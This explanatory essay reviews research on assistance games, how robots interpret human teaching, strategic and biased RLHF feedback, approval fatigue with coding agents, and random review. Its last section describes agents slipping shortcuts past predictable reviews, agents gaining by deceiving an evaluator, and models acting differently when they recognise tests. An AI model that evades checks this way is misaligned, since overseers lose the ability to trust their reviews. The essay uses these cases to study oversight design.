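*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined what researchers now call assistance games. A person and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on the person's preferences, but only the person knows them. The robot starts with a range of possible preferences and narrows it by watching what the person does. Both receive more reward when the robot is better informed, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although the rules of the game don't mention teaching or learning.

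In the paper's example, a person makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. The robot predicts that she will make whatever is worth most to her now.

| She makes | Value of her items | The robot then makes | Value of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
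| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

If she worked alone, she would make two staples. Knowing that the robot is watching, she makes one of each, which loses her 0.02 but gains her about 4 from what the robot does next. The robot wrongly infers that she values the two equally, so her adaptation makes its model less accurate about her behavior, though more useful to her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that learned which parts of a map were valuable by watching someone move through it. Across 500 random sets of preferences, the robot learned more from routes chosen to teach it than from routes that went straight to the best spot. The demonstrator was a program, so the result shows how much teaching can help, but not whether people teach well.

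The best solutions to these games also require the person and the robot to coordinate their strategies in advance, which the paper calls infeasible. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) shows how both could learn through repeated interaction instead. Its benchmark is about 63% of the best achievable result. After T rounds, their average shortfall from that benchmark shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T^(1/4), or 1/√T if they agree beforehand on a code that links the person's actions to the robot's strategies. Over 10,000 rounds, the shortfall shrinks by a factor of roughly 10 without the code and 100 with it. But the guarantee requires the person to follow a prescribed learning algorithm too, which few users would do.

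### Mistaking a plain act for a lesson

An AI assistant often can't tell whether someone is teaching it or just doing a task. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines whether it is worse to mistake teaching for ordinary behavior or ordinary behavior for teaching.

In their example, a robot knows that walking on pavement is always fine and thinks there is a 1/2 chance that walking on grass is fine too. If grass is fine, a person who isn't thinking about the robot is equally likely to walk on either surface, while a person who is teaching the robot always walks on the grass. If grass is forbidden, both stay on the pavement. Suppose the robot sees someone walk on the pavement. If it assumes the person isn't thinking about it, it lowers the chance that grass is fine to 1/3. If it assumes the person is teaching, it lowers the chance to zero, because a teacher would have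 walked on the grass if it were fine.

| What the person is doing | How the robot reads it | Average squared error of the robot's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | As a lesson | 0 |
| Teaching | Literally | 0.056 |
| Just walking | Literally | 0.167 |
| Just walking | As a lesson | 0.25 |

If the robot mistakes an ordinary walk for a lesson, it becomes wrongly certain, in a quarter of all cases in which it watches someone, that grass is forbidden. This mistake produces 4.5 times as much error as reading a lesson literally, which leaves the robot slightly too unsure.

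Milli and Dragan proved with three comparisons that the four pairings of person and robot rank in the same order in any game with a shared payoff. When the person teaches, a robot that expects lessons does at least as well as a literal one, because its behavior is the best response to teaching. When the robot is literal, a person who teaches does at least as well as one who acts plainly, because otherwise the person would have no reason to teach. When the person acts plainly, a literal robot does at least as well as one that expects lessons, because the literal robot's behavior is the best response to plain behavior.

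They also used data from 60 people who moved through a grid in which some colors of tile took away points. Some participants earned points only for their own moves, while others also earned points for a learner who would watch them. The literal robot was at least as good as the robot that expected teaching at inferring which colors were dangerous, even from people who were trying to teach, though its small advantage with them could have been chance. One reason is that people don't all teach the way the model assumes. The teaching model described only 70.0% of the people trying to teach better than the literal model did. In simulations with that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, which was still better than the literal robot, so people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

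A more accurate model of behavior doesn't always help an assistant infer what someone wants. Milli and Dragan prove this with nine invented observations. These could describe a user who wants quick work on three tasks and thorough work on six, and who replies "looks fine" on a third of each kind. A model with exactly those rates predicts the replies best. But if the assistant wrongly assumes that the two kinds of task are equally common, that model won't help it infer which kind of work the user wants from "looks fine." A model that makes this reply twice as likely on thorough tasks predicts replies less well, but it makes the assistant lean toward thorough work, which is right two times out of three. The less accurate model helps only because its error offsets the assistant's wrong assumption. If the assistant assumed correctly how common each kind of task is, the accurate model would be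 better for both predicting replies and inferring what the user wants.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes a case for treating a person's actions as lessons, even when the assistant's model of the person is inaccurate. Such an assistant responds more strongly to what a person does, which gives the person more control over the outcome. In the grass example, one walk moves its belief from 1/2 to 0 instead of to 1/3. This helps someone trying to correct the assistant, but it also makes a careless act more misleading. The choice therefore depends partly on whether users would rather repeat a correction or have the assistant read too much into an accident.

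Developers can also change people's behavior instead of the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested whether training people or rewording the question would make their choices fit the formula that a learning system assumes they follow. Both helped somewhat, though rewording had clear effects only in some settings. Here too, people's adaptation makes the system's model of them more accurate.

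### Raters who want different things

A system that serves many people can't share all their goals. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches several people choose among options and then tries to maximize their total payoff. Each person may gain by misleading the robot about what they like. But they also get the options they choose, so misleading it can mean accepting something they like less, which limits the temptation. This limit doesn't apply to a rater who clicks on the worse of two chatbot responses, because the rater gives up nothing by doing so.

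Suppose five people say how cautious a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and their honest answers are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. If the developer uses the average, the chatbot's level is set to 4. The person who wants 6 can raise it to 4.8 by answering 10. If the developer uses the median, the level stays at 4 even if that person answers 10. But the median also ignores how far apart the answers are. If the honest answers are 2, 2, 2, 10 and 10, the median is 2, while the average is 5.2.

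*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single strategic rater can, in the worst case, make an existing training method produce almost arbitrarily bad results. A method is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting, but with k raters, any such method may achieve only 1/k of the best possible total benefit. This is because, by a classic voting theorem, a strategy-proof method must either always follow one person or always choose between the same two options, and either rule can be terrible for everyone else.

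Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for a method that is approximately strategy-proof. It estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature of the system's behavior, and uses pessimistic estimates where data are scarce. The remaining incentive to misreport shrinks as each rater gives more feedback. Their guarantee requires that the system can adjust each feature independently, which may not hold if, for example, making a chatbot more cautious also makes it less helpful.

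Wojtowicz and colleagues analyze two methods that are fully strategy-proof in their model. One holds a separate vote on each question the system will face and counts only which answer people prefer, so nobody gains by exaggerating. The other picks one rater at random and follows that person's preferences on every question. Voting ignores how much people care. If 60 people would each gain 1 unit from one answer and 40 would each gain 3 from the other, the first answer wins and the total gain is 60 instead of 120.

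These results show that raters could gain by distorting their feedback, but not how many do. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats raters as strategic once they understand how a developer combines their answers, but many raters may not understand this. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers workers who give feedback repeatedly, for instance on a navigation app's routes, which gives them more chances to build up influence by misreporting.

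Other raters may have no settled preference to misreport. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. So a developer who sees puzzling feedback can't assume that raters are deliberately misreporting their preferences.

Feedback can mislead a system even if every rater is honest. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) examines the case where the person assigning the rating tasks can predict how raters will answer. Suppose Alice is more likely than Bob to call health advice unsafe, and Bob is more likely than Alice to call political answers unsafe. Giving Alice the health advice and Bob the political answers will produce more "unsafe" verdicts than the reverse, even though both raters do the same amount of work and answer truthfully.

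Liu and colleagues tested this by selecting from recorded judgments and training models on the selection. In four tests on chatbot safety, assigning raters to get more "unsafe" verdicts raised the share of new responses that the models flagged by 63, 5, 9 and 6 percentage points, compared with assignments that ignored past judgments. The last increase could be due to chance. With ratings of hazards in road videos, the researchers could raise or lower a model's scores by about 3.5 points out of 100. Fixing some of those assignments in advance, by a rule that ignored past judgments, narrowed the gap. The raters have no reason to change their behavior, since nothing they see would tell them about the scheme.

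### When approval becomes a habit

Users may also check an agent less carefully as they get used to it, without thinking about what it learns from them. Three sources provide relevant measurements. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. For its article on auto mode, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), Yu, Jia and colleagues studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code for public projects.

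| Measure | With less exposure | With more exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions in which users let every action through automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which users interrupted Claude Code | 5% | about 9% |
| Dangerous commands that testers refused | about 17% | about 5% |
| Reviews in which reviewers approved AI-written code | 27.9% | 42.4% |

The first two rows suggest that experienced users check differently, but not necessarily less. Anthropic attributes this to users letting the agent work until something needs correcting, rather than approving each step. But people who went on to use Claude Code for hundreds of sessions may have trusted it more from the start.

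The testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, while the automated check blocked 89% of them. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. They also had less to lose than most developers because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic also reports that real users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. Users are evidently willing to say no, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a routine command does.

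As Yu and colleagues' reviewers gained experience, they left 22% fewer comments per review. They weren't becoming more lenient in general, because approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. But the AI agents were updated during those months, and the researchers didn't measure code quality, so at least some of the extra approvals of AI-written code may have been deserved. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

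None of these people needed to know that a system was modeling them, so their behavior isn't adaptation, but it can cause the failure described in the argument. A model that always predicts approval would be right about 97% of Claude Code's requests but useless for the few that matter. The testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, so a system that learned from their decisions would predict that users don't mind such commands.

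A system that asks less after each approval can make this worse. Shukla and colleagues give the example of a developer who approves five changes to a file, after which Hedwig becomes less likely to ask about that file. A developer who read every request and refused one in five would have a 33% chance of approving five in a row. If she read only a quarter of the requests and approved the rest unread, the chance would rise to 77%, so the agent would tend to start asking less sooner when she paid less attention.

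Salerno and colleagues therefore advise developers of such tools not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. Hedwig partly guards against this mistake by also considering how carefully people review changes and by letting them withdraw a permission. It was tested with two invented developers, neither of whom got tired. With the cautious one, it asked about all four changes that needed approval, according to another AI model, while Claude Code with written rules asked about two. With the permissive one, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions.

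*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and argues that an agent that asks for approval more often can be less safe. Suppose a user catches 17% of dangerous commands in the first 50 requests of a session and 5% after that, which is roughly how Anthropic's testers performed. If the agent asks about 200 commands, with the dangerous ones spread evenly among them, the user catches 8% of the dangerous ones. If it asks only about the 50 riskiest, and these include nine tenths of the dangerous commands, the user catches about 15% of all the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives approval fatigue as a reason for replacing requests with an automated check.

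### Reviews that nobody can foresee

A review provides less assurance if the person or system under review can tell when it will happen or what the reviewer will check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that an agent that learns how its evaluator makes mistakes may gain by being dishonest.

Suppose a reviewer checks a tenth of the code changes a team produces with its agents, and 20 changes contain a shortcut the reviewer would reject. If the reviewer checks only on Fridays and the shortcuts all come on other days, the reviewer finds none. If each change has an independent 10% chance of review, the chance of finding at least one is 88%. Random checks also provide evidence about the changes nobody reviewed. If 100 randomly chosen changes are all clean, the reviewer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all changes contain such a shortcut. Clean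 checks on a hundred Fridays would not support that conclusion, for the same reason that air pollution readings on announced days understated the average.

AI models can also behave differently when they recognize a test, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reported more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated.

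Random timing doesn't help if the reviewer's method is predictable. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 25.2% of respondents said they focus on the command or title of a request, and such a reviewer would miss the same problems whenever the review took place. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, which helps if different people overlook different things. They also suggest a second inspection when one reviewer approves many changes in a row, but reviewers who know how many approvals trigger it can avoid it by occasionally rejecting something trivial.

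Irregular review can also reduce trust. A company could test its reviewers by slipping in fake dangerous requests, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. In earlier studies, people resisted restrictions more when they took them as a sign of distrust, so employees who found out about the tests might resent them. They might also dismiss a real warning as another test. If the company announced that it runs such tests, and how often, they would be less of a betrayal, and employees still wouldn't know which requests were fake.

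Random checks also cover some people more than others. If 100 developers each submit 20 changes and every change has a 10% chance of review, about 12 developers will have nothing reviewed and about 13 will have four or more changes reviewed. Reviewing exactly two changes from each developer would be fairer, but a developer whose first two changes were both reviewed would know that nobody will look at the other 18. The reviewer can avoid this by choosing the two after all 20 are finished, if a bad change can still be undone by then.
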